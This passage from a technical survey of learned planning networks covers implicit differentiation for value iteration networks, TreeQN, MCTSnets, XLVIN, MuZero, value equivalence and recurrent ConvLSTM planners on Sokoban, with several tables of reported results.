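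A square grid has eight such symmetries: four rotations, each with or without a reflection. SymVIN stores its values in eight channels, one per symmetry, and turning the map moves the values to new cells and permutes the channels. Zhao and colleagues prove that value iteration on a grid has the same symmetry, so the restriction doesn't exclude the correct algorithm. On 15×15 navigation maps, with 10,000 training maps and 30 updates, the restriction raised the success rate from 67.0% to 99.0%. Some runs still fluctuated, and an unusually high loss in the first epoch suggested that training was sensitive to the starting weights.

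ConvGPPN replaces the fully connected layers inside the GPPN's recurrent cell with convolutions. The version for implicit differentiation uses a GRU, a simpler gated cell than the LSTM, and takes the map as input at every update. The GPPNs that Lee and colleagues trained take the map as input only at the start. That would not work here because, if the updates converge to the same fixed point from any starting state, information that enters only through the starting state is lost.

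### Results on mazes and robot arms

Zhao, Xu and Wong trained each planner with 30, 50 and 80 forward updates and five random seeds. They used 10,000 training maps for each task and map size, and graphics cards with 11 GB of memory. The implicit planners simply repeated the update in the forward pass and used 15 iterations of Anderson acceleration in the backward pass.

On navigation maps of 15×15, 27×27 and 49×49 cells, memory limited the unrolled ConvGPPN most. It failed on the 27×27 maps with 80 updates and on the 49×49 maps with 50 or more. ID-ConvGPPN ran at every depth and was nearly perfect on the 49×49 maps with 80 updates. Its backward pass took about the same time regardless of the number of forward updates. The unrolled SymVIN needed less memory but failed to converge on 15×15 maps with 80 updates, where ID-SymVIN learned reliably.

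Other tasks involve a robot arm with two joints. Each pair of joint angles is a cell on a grid, with 20 degrees per cell on the 18×18 grid and 10 on the 36×36 grid. Obstacles around the arm block some of the cells. In the workspace task, the network has to infer the blocked cells from an image of the obstacles. In visual navigation, it has to infer a 15×15 map from panoramic images. The table gives the mean success rate and standard deviation over all seeds and depths.

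| | Arm, 18×18 | Arm, 36×36 | Arm, workspace image | Visual navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 89.7% ± 8.0 | 74.8% ± 8.2 | 81.0% ± 3.8 | 66.1% ± 8.9 |
| ID-VIN | 80.5% ± 7.0 | 56.3% ± 20.9 | 77.2% ± 7.2 | 62.5% ± 15.9 |
| SymVIN | 55.2% ± 49.5 | 65.7% ± 47.1 | 82.2% ± 24.7 | 96.0% ± 4.2 |
| ID-SymVIN | 99.6% ± 0.1 | 98.5% ± 1.4 | 87.6% ± 24.1 | 86.4% ± 30.3 |
| ConvGPPN | 79.7% ± 20.7 | 70.6% ± 36.1 | 70.2% ± 19.4 | 81.8% ± 31.0 |
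| ID-ConvGPPN | 97.3% ± 0.7 | 93.6% ± 1.7 | 92.6% ± 1.8 | 98.9% ± 0.3 |

SymVIN's average of 55.2% has a standard deviation of 49.5, which is about what we would expect if eight of the 15 runs were almost perfect and seven failed almost completely. ID-SymVIN eliminated these failures on the first two tasks but not on the other two, where the network also had to learn the map.

Averaging over depths understates how well the unrolled planners would do in practice, since a user could choose the depth that works best. Zhao and colleagues had already trained the unrolled SymVIN and ConvGPPN on the 18×18 arm task with 27 updates, and both succeeded in 99.98% of cases. On that task, the advantage of implicit differentiation was that it remained reliable at greater depths.

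### Where the instability lies

Zhao, Xu and Wong attribute the divergence mainly to the forward pass, where further updates can move the values away from a fixed point. This can't be the whole explanation, because with the same weights, 80 forward updates of SymVIN give the same values however the gradients are computed. If ID-SymVIN trains and SymVIN does not, their different gradients must have led to different weights.

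The short backward pass may be as important as the fixed point. If each step back enlarged a gradient by a factor of 1.1, 80 steps would enlarge it about 2,000-fold, but 15 plain steps only about fourfold. Running 80 updates and backpropagating through only the last 15 would have been a useful control, because it would also have limited gradient growth without assuming that the values had settled.

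A short backward pass also limits how far the training signal can travel. With kernels of width 3, each backward iteration of ID-VIN moves the signal one cell, and Anderson acceleration can't extend this range because it only combines earlier guesses. The signal therefore travels fewer than 15 cells in 15 iterations, yet 15 iterations worked well even on 49×49 maps. A plausible explanation is that weights learned over short distances also work over long ones, as in DT-VIN.

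The plain VIN, which has no gates or symmetry, did worse with implicit differentiation on all four tasks. The drops on the first two arm tasks are about three standard errors, while those on the other two could be noise. The VIN's forward pass usually settled quickly and extra updates did little harm, so implicit differentiation had little instability to remove. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, VINs with wider kernels collapsed.

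Implicit differentiation may also have a drawback, since it works only if the values themselves converge. An unrolled VIN gets the exact gradient of whatever it computes, even if its values never converge, and such values can still give a correct policy, as in the corridor without discounting.

Zhao, Xu and Wong don't expect implicit differentiation to improve the final performance of a planner that can be trained either way. They also tried penalising large Jacobians, which had helped other equilibrium models, but this lowered ID-VIN's success rate. An implicit version of a transformer planner did poorly, and its relative change from one update to the next never fell below about 0.1, compared with 0.01 or less for the other planners.

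### Too few forward updates and larger maps

With only about ten forward updates, the implicit planners lost more performance than the unrolled ones. As the one-state example shows, this is because an unrolled network with ten updates has the correct gradient for ten updates, whereas the implicit formula combines values that haven't converged with the Jacobian of a fixed point the network hasn't reached. Zhao, Xu and Wong recommend unrolled differentiation for short planners and implicit differentiation starting at roughly 30 to 50 updates.

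On 75×75 maps, ID-ConvGPPN was almost perfect with 120 forward updates, while the unrolled version ran out of memory. The unrolled SymVIN mostly failed to converge with 80 updates. ID-SymVIN was less stable than ID-ConvGPPN but did better than the unrolled SymVIN at the latter's best depth. Neither the unrolled VIN nor ID-VIN achieved a meaningful success rate, so differentiating at the fixed point was not enough on its own to train a plain VIN at this size.

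Planners trained on 15×15 maps and tested on maps of up to 99×99 did about equally well with either kind of gradient, though ConvGPPN did better than ID-ConvGPPN. The number of updates stayed the same for the larger maps, which limited how far information could travel. Implicit differentiation reduces the computing resources needed to train on large maps, but it doesn't make a planner trained on small maps generalise better.

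### Learning a model for control

*Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues, 2022) used the same theorem to train a model of the environment. Its method, optimal model design, treats the optimal action values as a function of the model's weights and adjusts those weights so that the resulting policy earns more reward. The usual approach instead trains the model to predict the next state and reward accurately, then plans with it.

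They replaced the maximum in the Bellman update with a smooth version:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\longrightarrow\; \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this approaches the ordinary maximum. Ties are no longer a problem. If two actions are both worth 1 and $\alpha = 0.01$, the result is about 1.007, and each action receives half of the gradient.

The method is most useful when the model is too simple to represent the environment. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Nikishin and colleagues limited the size of the model's hidden layers. With three hidden units, the average squared error in predicting the next state was about 0.01 after the usual training, 4.3 after optimal model design, and 1.5 with no training. Although the model from optimal model design predicted worse than an untrained one, it led to higher rewards than the accurate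 model. It also coped better with irrelevant noise in the state, and results on a simulated running robot were similar.

This is strong evidence for Tamar and colleagues' assumption that a latent MDP can be useful without being accurate. Unlike the loss that Jiang criticised, this one directly measures the consequences of planning with the model. In theory, it also gives a tighter bound on the error in the action values. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for an ordinary model is $10\varepsilon_r + 45\varepsilon_p$, where $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are its largest errors in rewards and transition probabilities. The bound for optimal model design is $10\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the true and learned Bellman updates when both are applied to the learned action values.

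For larger problems, Nikishin and colleagues approximated the action values with a neural network and replaced the inverse in the gradient formula with the identity matrix. They saw no benefit from keeping the inverse. A maze planner may still need it, because the inverse in a VIN carries the training signal from cell to cell, whereas theirs links the weights of a value network. In the one-state example, dropping the inverse would reduce the gradient from 100 to 10 without changing its sign.

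### Later equilibrium planners

Li, Sun and Mu (2024), in *Closed-loop Long-horizon Robotic Planning via Equilibrium Sequence Modeling*, applied the idea to a language model that plans household tasks by rewriting its draft until the plan stops changing. They too dropped the inverse, which turns training into ordinary supervised learning. The model receives its own final plan as input and learns to output the correct one.

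In simulated homes not used in training, the planner completed 65.3% of tasks, compared with 41.1% for the same language model with standard supervised training and 51.6% for a method that searches a tree of plans. When the tasks were also new, the planner completed 40.3%, only slightly more than tree search at 38.7%. The theorem only loosely justifies the approach here, because a written plan consists of discrete words and has no derivative.

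In *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026), the network refines an answer until it approximately reaches a fixed point. With about 1,000 training examples, a version with 27 million weights solved 93.1% of the mazes in the Maze-Hard benchmark, while one with 7 million weights solved 46.7%.

In its language-modelling experiments, approximating the gradient by replacing the inverse with the identity barely affected the quality of the predictions. The full calculation took 2.7 times as long per training step and used 4.8 times as much memory. For the mazes, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad used a more accurate approximation because they considered the identity too crude for small networks trained on few examples. The language experiments also confirm that the network has to add the input at every update. When it added the input only at the start, 12.4% of the predictions converged,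 compared with 99.7% when it did so every time.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a correct plan. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) found that in networks trained with truncated gradients, answers closer to a fixed point were usually more accurate, but some networks also had stable fixed points at wrong answers.

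## Networks shaped like tree search, and planners trained separately

A VIN updates every cell of a map at once, so it needs a map with one cell per state. Video games and most physical tasks don't come with such a map, and they have far too many states to list. Planners for these problems usually start from the agent's current state and predict only what its next few actions would lead to, but the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps they look ahead. An Atari game with 18 actions has 5,832 possible sequences of three actions.

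### TreeQN and ATreeC

Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, put a small tree of predicted futures inside a network. A convolutional encoder turns the current screen into a vector $z$. For each action $a$, a learned transition function predicts the next vector $z_a$, and other small networks predict the immediate reward and the value of the new state. TreeQN applies the same functions to each predicted state until the tree reaches its full depth. It then passes the values back to the root:

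$$Q(z,a) = r(z,a) + \gamma\, V^{(\lambda)}(z_a),$$

$$V^{(\lambda)}(z) = \begin{cases} V(z) & \text{at full depth,} \\ (1-\lambda)\,V(z) + \lambda\, b\big(Q(z,\cdot)\big) & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

Here $V(z)$ is the directly predicted value, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the deeper part of the tree gets. The backup function $b$ is a softmax-weighted average of the action values:

$$b(x) = \sum_i x_i\, \text{softmax}(x)_i.$$

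With $\lambda = 1$ and a maximum in place of $b$, this would be an ordinary Bellman update with deterministic transitions. The average $b$ gives branches with lower values a training signal, as in the softmax VIN of Jin and colleagues. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, it returns 0.73 instead of 1, and 93% of the gradient goes to the better action and 7% to the other. A learned sharpness setting, which would let the average approach a maximum, made no difference in the experiments.

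The training gradient passes from the root's action values through every branch to the encoder. TreeQN trains with Q-learning. ATreeC adds a softmax that turns the action values into move probabilities, and trains with an actor-critic method, which adjusts the policy directly using a separate value estimate. Farquhar and colleagues rescaled each state vector to length 1 before every transition, so that repeated transitions could not make it grow or shrink. Their trees were at most three steps deep, which avoided the long products of Jacobians that make VINs hard to train.

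Farquhar and colleagues also tested two auxiliary losses on the Atari game Seaquest. One trained the predicted rewards to match the rewards the agent received, and a moderate amount of it improved the score. The other trained the predicted state vectors to match the encodings of the states that followed, and it didn't help. The researchers suggest that the reward loss works because rewards are part of the value the network is already learning, while the state loss has a different objective.

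In a box-pushing game on an 8×8 grid, TreeQN did much better than DQN, a standard network that estimates action values without a tree. Trees of depth 2 and 3 beat a tree of depth 1. The table gives average scores over five seeds for six of the nine Atari games tested. The deeper DQN has extra layers but no branches, and A2C is the actor-critic method without a tree.

| | DQN | Deeper DQN | TreeQN, depth 1 | TreeQN, depth 2 | A2C | ATreeC, depth 1 | ATreeC, depth 2 |
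|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,969 | 1,906 | 2,321 | 2,497 | 2,673 | 3,448 | 2,813 |
| Crazy Climber | 71,623 | 53,101 | 107,983 | 104,932 | 102,776 | 102,546 | 110,712 |
| Enduro | 625 | 745 | 800 | 825 | 642 | 678 | 649 |
| Frostbite | 3,968 | 493 | 2,254 | 581 | 297 | 1,035 | 281 |
| Q*Bert | 14,468 | 15,094 | 15,688 | 15,970 | 24,451 | 25,159 | 25,459 |
| Seaquest | 3,465 | 3,575 | 9,302 | 8,241 | 1,734 | 1,734 | 2,176 |

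TreeQN's second level raised the score in six of the nine games, mostly by a little. Most of its advantage over DQN was already there at depth 1, where the tree only splits each action's value into a reward and the value of the next state. This split is useful, but it hardly counts as planning. The trees were also hard to read as plans, because the agent often did not follow the highest-scoring branch. Farquhar and colleagues think deeper trees didn't help more because learning good transitions for Atari is difficult.

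### Planners that follow single sequences

*The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) uses an abstract model without actions, rolled forward for up to 16 steps. Each step produces an internal reward, discount and value. The network combines the value estimates from all depths with learned weights, and its loss applies to each estimate, so early steps get a direct training signal, as they do with DT-VIN's highway loss. On random mazes and a simulated pool table, the Predictron made better predictions than ordinary deep networks at every depth tested. Its main limitation is that it predicts the outcome of a fixed way of behaving and doesn't choose actions.

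*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions. Its network (VPN) expands the four most promising actions at each of the first three levels of its tree and only the best one after that. The agent uses the tree to choose its actions and to compute training targets. The gradient passes only through the model's predictions along the sequence of actions the agent took, not through the tree.

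In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) first trained a model to predict the next video frame and then froze it. For each possible action, the agent generates one imagined sequence, usually five steps long, and an LSTM condenses the sequence into a vector. The policy network receives these vectors along with features taken directly from the current frame. Gradients train the LSTM and the policy network. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets without getting them stuck, the agent solved 85% of levels, compared with under 60% for a standard agent. Its main drawback is speed, since each decision requires generating several frames for every action.

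A tree can't list every choice when actions are continuous. In *Universal Planning Networks*, Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018) start from a random sequence of actions and improve it by gradient descent, so that the predicted final state moves closer to an encoded picture of the goal. Training compares the finished plan with an expert's actions and backpropagates through every round of improvement. For a 10-step plan refined 20 times, that means backpropagating through 200 applications of the learned model. The method also needs expert demonstrations, although Srinivas and colleagues found that it needed fewer than ordinary imitation learning.

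### MCTSnets and the gradient of a discrete choice

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) expands only some branches. Each simulation starts at the current state, follows promising actions until it reaches a state outside the tree, and evaluates that state. It then updates the average scores of the states it passed through. Later simulations use these averages to choose actions.

Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, replaced each rule in this procedure with a small network. Every state in the tree has a vector of 128 numbers instead of an average score. One network produces the vector for a new state, another picks the branch to follow, and a third updates a parent's vector $h$ from its child's. After the last simulation, a fourth network reads the root's vector and outputs the move. The update has the form

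$$h \leftarrow h + g \odot f,$$

where $f$ is a proposed change and the gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1. An ungated version became numerically unstable with more than 25 simulations. This is further evidence for the benefit of gates, from a planner that has no grid.

Backpropagation can train all of these parts except the network that picks branches, because a small change in its weights usually leaves the picks unchanged. Guez and colleagues got around this by treating the picks as random. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be all the branches sampled during a search, $\pi(\mathbf{z}|s)$ their probability, and $p(a^*|s,\mathbf{z})$ the probability that the finished search gives to the correct move $a^*$. The loss is the average of $-\log p(a^*|s,\mathbf{z})$, and its gradient is

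$$\nabla \ell = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\Big[ \nabla \log p(a^*|s,\mathbf{z}) + \log p(a^*|s,\mathbf{z})\, \nabla \log \pi(\mathbf{z}|s) \Big].$$

The first term is ordinary backpropagation with the branches held fixed. The second, known as REINFORCE, makes picks that led to a confident correct answer more likely. It requires only the derivative of a pick's probability, which exists even though the pick is discrete.

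This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. A search involves many picks, and the second term gives all of them the same score. To separate their contributions, Guez and colleagues computed the loss $\ell_m$ that the network would have had if it had stopped after simulation $m$. They then scored the picks in simulation $m$ by the improvements that followed:

$$R_m = \sum_{m' \ge m} \gamma^{\,m'-m}\, (\ell_{m'-1} - \ell_{m'}).$$

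The $\gamma$ here discounts later simulations and is unrelated to the discounting of rewards. Suppose the correct move has a probability of 22% after the second simulation, 67% after the third and 41% after the fourth and last. The losses are 1.5, 0.4 and 0.9. REINFORCE would score every pick at −0.9. With $\gamma = 1$, the third simulation scores 0.6 and the fourth −0.5, so the pick that lowered the loss scores higher than the one that raised it. The estimate is still correct on average, because picks can't affect earlier losses. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the third simulation scores 0.85. Values below 1 introduce some bias but reduce the noise, and they worked better in the experiments.

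In Sokoban on a 10×10 grid with four boxes, an MCTSnet with 25 simulations per move solved 84% of levels. Standard MCTS with a learned value network solved about 30% with the same number of simulations and needed 20 times as many to match MCTSnet. A stronger version of standard MCTS that also used a learned policy solved about 65%.

The learned choice of branches accounts for only part of this. An MCTSnet that picked branches at random did reasonably well, and one that followed a separately trained policy came close to the best result. The vectors, which train by ordinary backpropagation, seem to have contributed much of the rest. Guez and colleagues also gave the network a perfect simulator of the game and correct moves to imitate, from an MCTS with about 2,000 simulations per step. The experiments show that a network can learn to search efficiently when a slower search already works.

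### XLVIN: learning value iteration before the task

Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, trained the planning part of their network, XLVIN, before it saw the task:

1. They generated random decision problems with 20 states and eight actions, where each action leads to a randomly chosen state.
2. They ran exact value iteration on each problem and recorded the values after every update.
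3. They trained a graph network, which passes messages between connected states, to predict each set of values from the previous one. Its first part turns the values into vectors, its middle part does the update, and its last part turns the vectors back into values.
4. They kept only the middle part, called the executor, and froze its weights.

In the real task, an encoder $z$ turns each observation into a vector, and a transition model $T$ predicts how each action changes it. The two train with the loss

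$$d\big(z(s)+T(z(s),a),\; z(s')\big) + \max\big(0,\; \xi - d(z(\tilde s), z(s'))\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance, $s'$ is the state that followed, and $\tilde s$ is another state picked at random. The first term pulls the prediction towards the real outcome. The second pushes different states at least $\xi$ apart, which prevents the encoder from giving every state the same vector.

To choose an action, XLVIN expands a full tree up to four steps deep and runs the executor once per level. The policy network then receives the root's vector from both before and after planning. XLVIN trains with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The executor's weights are fixed in advance, but the PPO gradient still passes through it into the transition model and encoder.

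Deac and colleagues argue that planners like ATreeC have an "algorithmic bottleneck" because they reduce each predicted state to a reward and a value before the backup. If either number is wrong, as many are early in training, the backup has no other information to correct it with. XLVIN's executor works on whole vectors instead, so it doesn't depend on any single number being right.

They tested the argument on synthetic problems by adding random noise to the inputs of both exact value iteration and the executor. Without noise, exact value iteration chose better actions, but the executor soon did better as the noise increased. The test somewhat favours vectors. If a vector repeats the same information in 64 places, averaging the copies cuts independent noise to one eighth. A badly trained encoder's errors are unlikely to be independent, so real vectors may be less robust than this test suggests.

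In four control tasks, the agents had only a few attempts to learn from. Higher scores are better. The maximum in CartPole is 200. A score of −500 in Acrobot or −200 in MountainCar means the agent never reached the goal. The last column gives scores for agents whose executor was trained on synthetic problems that roughly imitate CartPole.

| | Attempts | PPO alone | ATreeC | XLVIN | XLVIN, CartPole-like training |
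|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 10 | 104.6 ± 48.5 | 117.1 ± 56.2 | 199.2 ± 1.6 | 195.2 ± 5.0 |
| Acrobot | 100 | −500 ± 0 | −500 ± 0 | −353.1 ± 120.3 | −245.4 ± 48.4 |
| MountainCar | 100 | −200 ± 0 | −200 ± 0 | −185.6 ± 8.1 | −168.9 ± 24.7 |
| LunarLander | 250 | 90.5 ± 9.5 | 84.0 ± 5.4 | 99.3 ± 6.8 | – |

XLVIN clearly learned faster on the first three tasks, although its MountainCar score is close to the minimum. On LunarLander, its lead over PPO is less than two standard errors. It also learned faster than ATreeC early in training on four Atari games, with trees only one or two steps deep.

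Differences other than the bottleneck could also explain the result. XLVIN's policy network receives the root's vector from before planning, so it can ignore a bad plan, while ATreeC's policy depends entirely on the backup. The PPO baseline had no transition model, so it also lacked the extra loss that trains XLVIN's encoder. Comparing XLVIN with a PPO agent that had this loss but no executor would have shown how much the planning contributed.

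### MuZero: searching outside the gradient

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero. It has an encoder, a model that predicts the next internal state and reward for an action, and a network that predicts a policy and a value from any internal state. For each move, MCTS runs on the learned model and produces an improved policy from how often the search tried each action.

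Training replays a recorded game. From position $t$, the model runs forward for $K = 5$ steps on the actions that the agent played, with the loss

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(G_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The predicted reward $r^k$ should match the real reward $u$, the value $v^k$ should match the later outcome $G$, and the policy $p^k$ should match the search's policy $\pi$. The last term penalizes large weights. The search's policy is a fixed target, so no gradient passes through the search. This avoids the noisy gradient estimates that MCTSnets need for their discrete choices, and a longer search takes no extra memory in the backward pass.

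Gradients do pass through the model's five steps, but Schrittwieser and colleagues halve them at each step, so a gradient from the fifth step reaches the encoder at 1/32 of its strength. They also rescale each internal state to lie between 0 and 1. These measures address the same problem as gates and softmax kernels in a VIN, but over five steps instead of hundreds.

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier method. Search also provided useful training targets. On Ms. Pacman, the same network trained with ordinary Q-learning and no search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

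### Value equivalence

MuZero's internal states don't have to resemble real ones. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model does have to get right. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$, let

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

be the result of one Bellman update that follows $\pi$ instead of taking the maximum. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if it gives the same result for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

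Suppose the background of a game turns red or blue at random without affecting play. A correct model has to predict each colour half of the time. A model that always predicts red is value equivalent as long as every function in $\mathcal{V}$ ignores the background. If $\mathcal{V}$ gains a function that gives red and blue different values, the model is no longer value equivalent.

Larger sets of policies and functions therefore allow fewer models. With 10 states, two actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities have 180 free parameters. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound that leaves at most 100 of them free once the model matches the environment for two policies that differ in every state and five linearly independent functions. With ten such functions, only the true transitions remain. Grimm and colleagues also prove that when the model class is limited, fitting the observed transitions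 as closely as possible can miss a value-equivalent model in that class. This is consistent with Nikishin and colleagues' CartPole results, where a model that predicted badly led to better control than an accurate one.

Grimm and colleagues argue that the value equivalence principle explains the success of VINs, the Predictron, VPN, TreeQN and MuZero. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the value-aware model learning loss as a related approach that compares Bellman updates with a maximum. Voelcker and colleagues later criticised the value-aware model learning family.

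The definition guarantees nothing about policies outside $\Pi$, but a planner has to consider actions the agent hasn't tried. Jiang's second counterexample is based on this gap. MuZero is partly protected because when its search overrates a line of play, the agent tends to play it, and the worse-than-predicted result becomes training data. A planner that learns from a fixed set of recordings doesn't get this correction.

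### Neural Value Iteration

You, Çakır and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Value Iteration*, went further and kept the Bellman updates outside the networks as well. They worked on problems where the agent can't see the state and has to act on a belief $b$, as QMDP-Net does. Exact solvers represent the value of a belief as

$$V(b) = \max_{\alpha} \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s),$$

where each vector $\alpha$ lists the value of one plan from every state. One of their test problems has 419 million states, so a single vector would take about 1.7 gigabytes at four bytes per number. They replaced each vector with a small network that takes a state and returns its value, which needs less than 20 megabytes.

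For a given belief, the algorithm simulates every action, uses the existing networks to estimate the values of the resulting states, and selects the best action. It then samples a set of states and computes a target for each by averaging the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The algorithm trains a new network on these targets by ordinary regression and adds it to the collection. Gradients never pass through the earlier networks, so backpropagation is no harder after hundreds of updates than after one. Errors can still build up from update to update, as overestimation does in a VIN, because each network learns from the predictions of earlier ones.

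The table gives average returns on RockSample, where a robot with a noisy sensor has to find and collect good rocks on a grid. SARSOP stores full vectors. MCVI's updates are similar to Neural Value Iteration's, but it runs new simulations whenever it needs a value. POMCGS is based on tree search, and recurrent PPO learns a policy without planning.

| Grid size, rocks | SARSOP | POMCGS | MCVI | Recurrent PPO | Neural Value Iteration |
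|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, 8 rocks | 21.6 | 20.2 | 17.3 | 7.7 | 19.0 |
| 11×11, 11 rocks | 19.1 | 18.5 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 17.5 |
| 15×15, 15 rocks | – | 13.5 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 13.6 |
| 20×20, 20 rocks | – | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 12.3 |

Solvers without neural networks did better on the two smaller problems. On the largest, Neural Value Iteration scored more than twice as much as any other method. Every method except PPO had a 24-hour limit. The comparison with MCVI is the most informative, because it mainly tests the effect of storing values in networks. The PPO scores are a less reliable baseline, since You et al. note that other researchers have reported higher PPO scores on RockSample.

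The method needs a simulator of the problem and must first divide any continuous actions or observations into a small number of options. It shows that networks can make value iteration scale when the problem's rules are available, but not that they can learn those rules.

### What separation gains and loses

The closest comparison between training through a tree and training separately from it is TreeQN against VPN. At depth 2, TreeQN scored higher than VPN in seven of nine Atari games, but Farquhar and colleagues' own DQN, which has no planner, also beat VPN in six of the nine. Other differences in the training setup could therefore explain much of TreeQN's lead. None of these studies trained the same agent both with and without a gradient through its search.

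Experiments by Weber and colleagues show more clearly where end-to-end training helps. They gave their agent a deliberately poor model, whose predicted frames had missing and duplicated objects. The agent did about as well as with the good model, even though the model was frozen and training could not correct its predictions. When they replaced the LSTM with a fixed rule that added up the predicted rewards and the value of the last state, the agent with the good model did about as well as one with no model, and the agent with the poor model did far worse. Training the part that interprets the predictions was therefore enough to make the agent robust. This supports the bottleneck argument better than the noise test does, because the errors came from a real learned model.

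Separation also makes it possible to change the planner after training. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, and its model still performed about as well as AlphaZero's perfect one in searches of up to ten seconds. Extra computation can lower the performance of a VIN-like planner, as it did when more updates reduced QMDP-Net's success rate on one of two building maps. In Atari, more search helped MuZero only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models were less accurate. The agent also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone, so by the end of training that network already provided much of the benefit of planning without any search.

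## General recurrent networks that learn to plan without built-in structure

By the end of training, MuZero's policy network could play Atari games well with almost no search, which suggests that a network might learn to plan without a built-in or external planner. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* by training a recurrent network made of standard parts with reinforcement learning alone. It solved more Sokoban puzzles than any of the networks with built-in planning structure that they compared it with. Later studies of its weights found a learned algorithm that has much in common with value iteration.

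### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

The network consists of ConvLSTM layers. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state is a grid with a vector of numbers in every cell, and which computes its gates with convolutions. Each cell updates from its neighbourhood, as in a GPPN. Each layer keeps 32 numbers per cell in its memory and 32 in its hidden state, and the kernels are three cells wide.

A Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC$(D,N)$, stacks $D$ of these layers and runs the whole stack $N$ times before each move. Let $f_\theta$ be one pass through the stack, $i_t$ the encoded picture of the board at move $t$, and $s_{t-1}$ the state left over from the previous move. The new state is

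$$s_t = \underbrace{f_\theta(\cdots f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t)\cdots, i_t)}_{N \text{ times}}.$$

Each pass is called a tick. The layers have separate weights, and every tick reuses them. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs three ticks per move, so it performs nine layers of computation per move. A DRC also keeps its state between moves and can continue an unfinished computation on the next move, whereas a VIN starts over at every move.

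The top layer's output also feeds the bottom layer at the next tick. Every cell receives a summary of each layer's state over the whole board, so information can travel further than one cell per convolution. Fully connected layers then convert the entire grid into move probabilities and a value estimate. Removing the top-to-bottom feedback made the results more variable and slightly worse, while removing the summary only slowed early learning.

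Guez and colleagues trained the network with an actor-critic method and backpropagated through 20 moves at a time. For DRC(3,3), that means applying the same weights for 60 ticks, about as many repeats as in Lee and colleagues' deepest planners.

The design still uses the same local rule for every cell, which helps with grid puzzles. But no part of it represents a reward, a value or the effect of a move.

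### Results on grid maps and Sokoban

The first comparison used 32×32 maps with random square obstacles, which is very similar to the task Tamar and colleagues designed the VIN for. The table shows the share of maps solved.

| | After 1 million steps | After 10 million steps | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 30% | 99% | 4,350,000 |
| VIN | 80% | 97% | 20,000 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 90% | 5,160,000 |

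The VIN learned much faster at first, as a model with a good inductive bias should, and had about 200 times fewer weights than the DRC. The DRC finished with a small lead, which may be slightly understated because Guez and colleagues averaged the VIN's five best runs from a sweep of 64 settings but ran the DRC with fixed settings they had tuned on Sokoban. Lee and colleagues had found a similar final advantage for the GPPN over the VIN.

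The Sokoban levels had four boxes on a 10×10 board. The agent cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table gives the share of test levels solved.

| | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% | 2,040,000 |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% | 52,600,000 |
| Convolutional network | 25% | 92% | 2,090,000 |
| Imagination-Augmented Agents | 21% | 84% | 7,780,000 |
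| LSTM without a grid | 5% | 74% | 2,150,000 |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% | 3,270,000 |
| VIN | 12% | 56% | 63,000 |

The DRC's biggest advantage was its learning speed. A ResNet, a deep convolutional network with skip connections, eventually came within three points of the DRC. Even the ordinary convolutional network beat all three designs with built-in planning structure.

Some of the networks with built-in planning structure were at a disadvantage. The original Imagination-Augmented Agents solved 90% of levels with a pre-trained model of the game and an endless supply of new levels. In this comparison, the agents had to learn the model during the task from a fixed set of levels. ATreeC was trained without its auxiliary reward loss, and it searched at most three moves ahead, while a typical solution takes about 30 moves.

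### Whether Sokoban is a fair test of a VIN

A VIN needs a map with one cell per state, but a Sokoban state includes the positions of the boxes as well as the agent's. On an empty 8×8 playing area, four boxes and an agent can be arranged in about 38 million ways, and walls reduce this number only somewhat. Exact value iteration needs a value for each arrangement, but the VIN had only a 10×10 grid.

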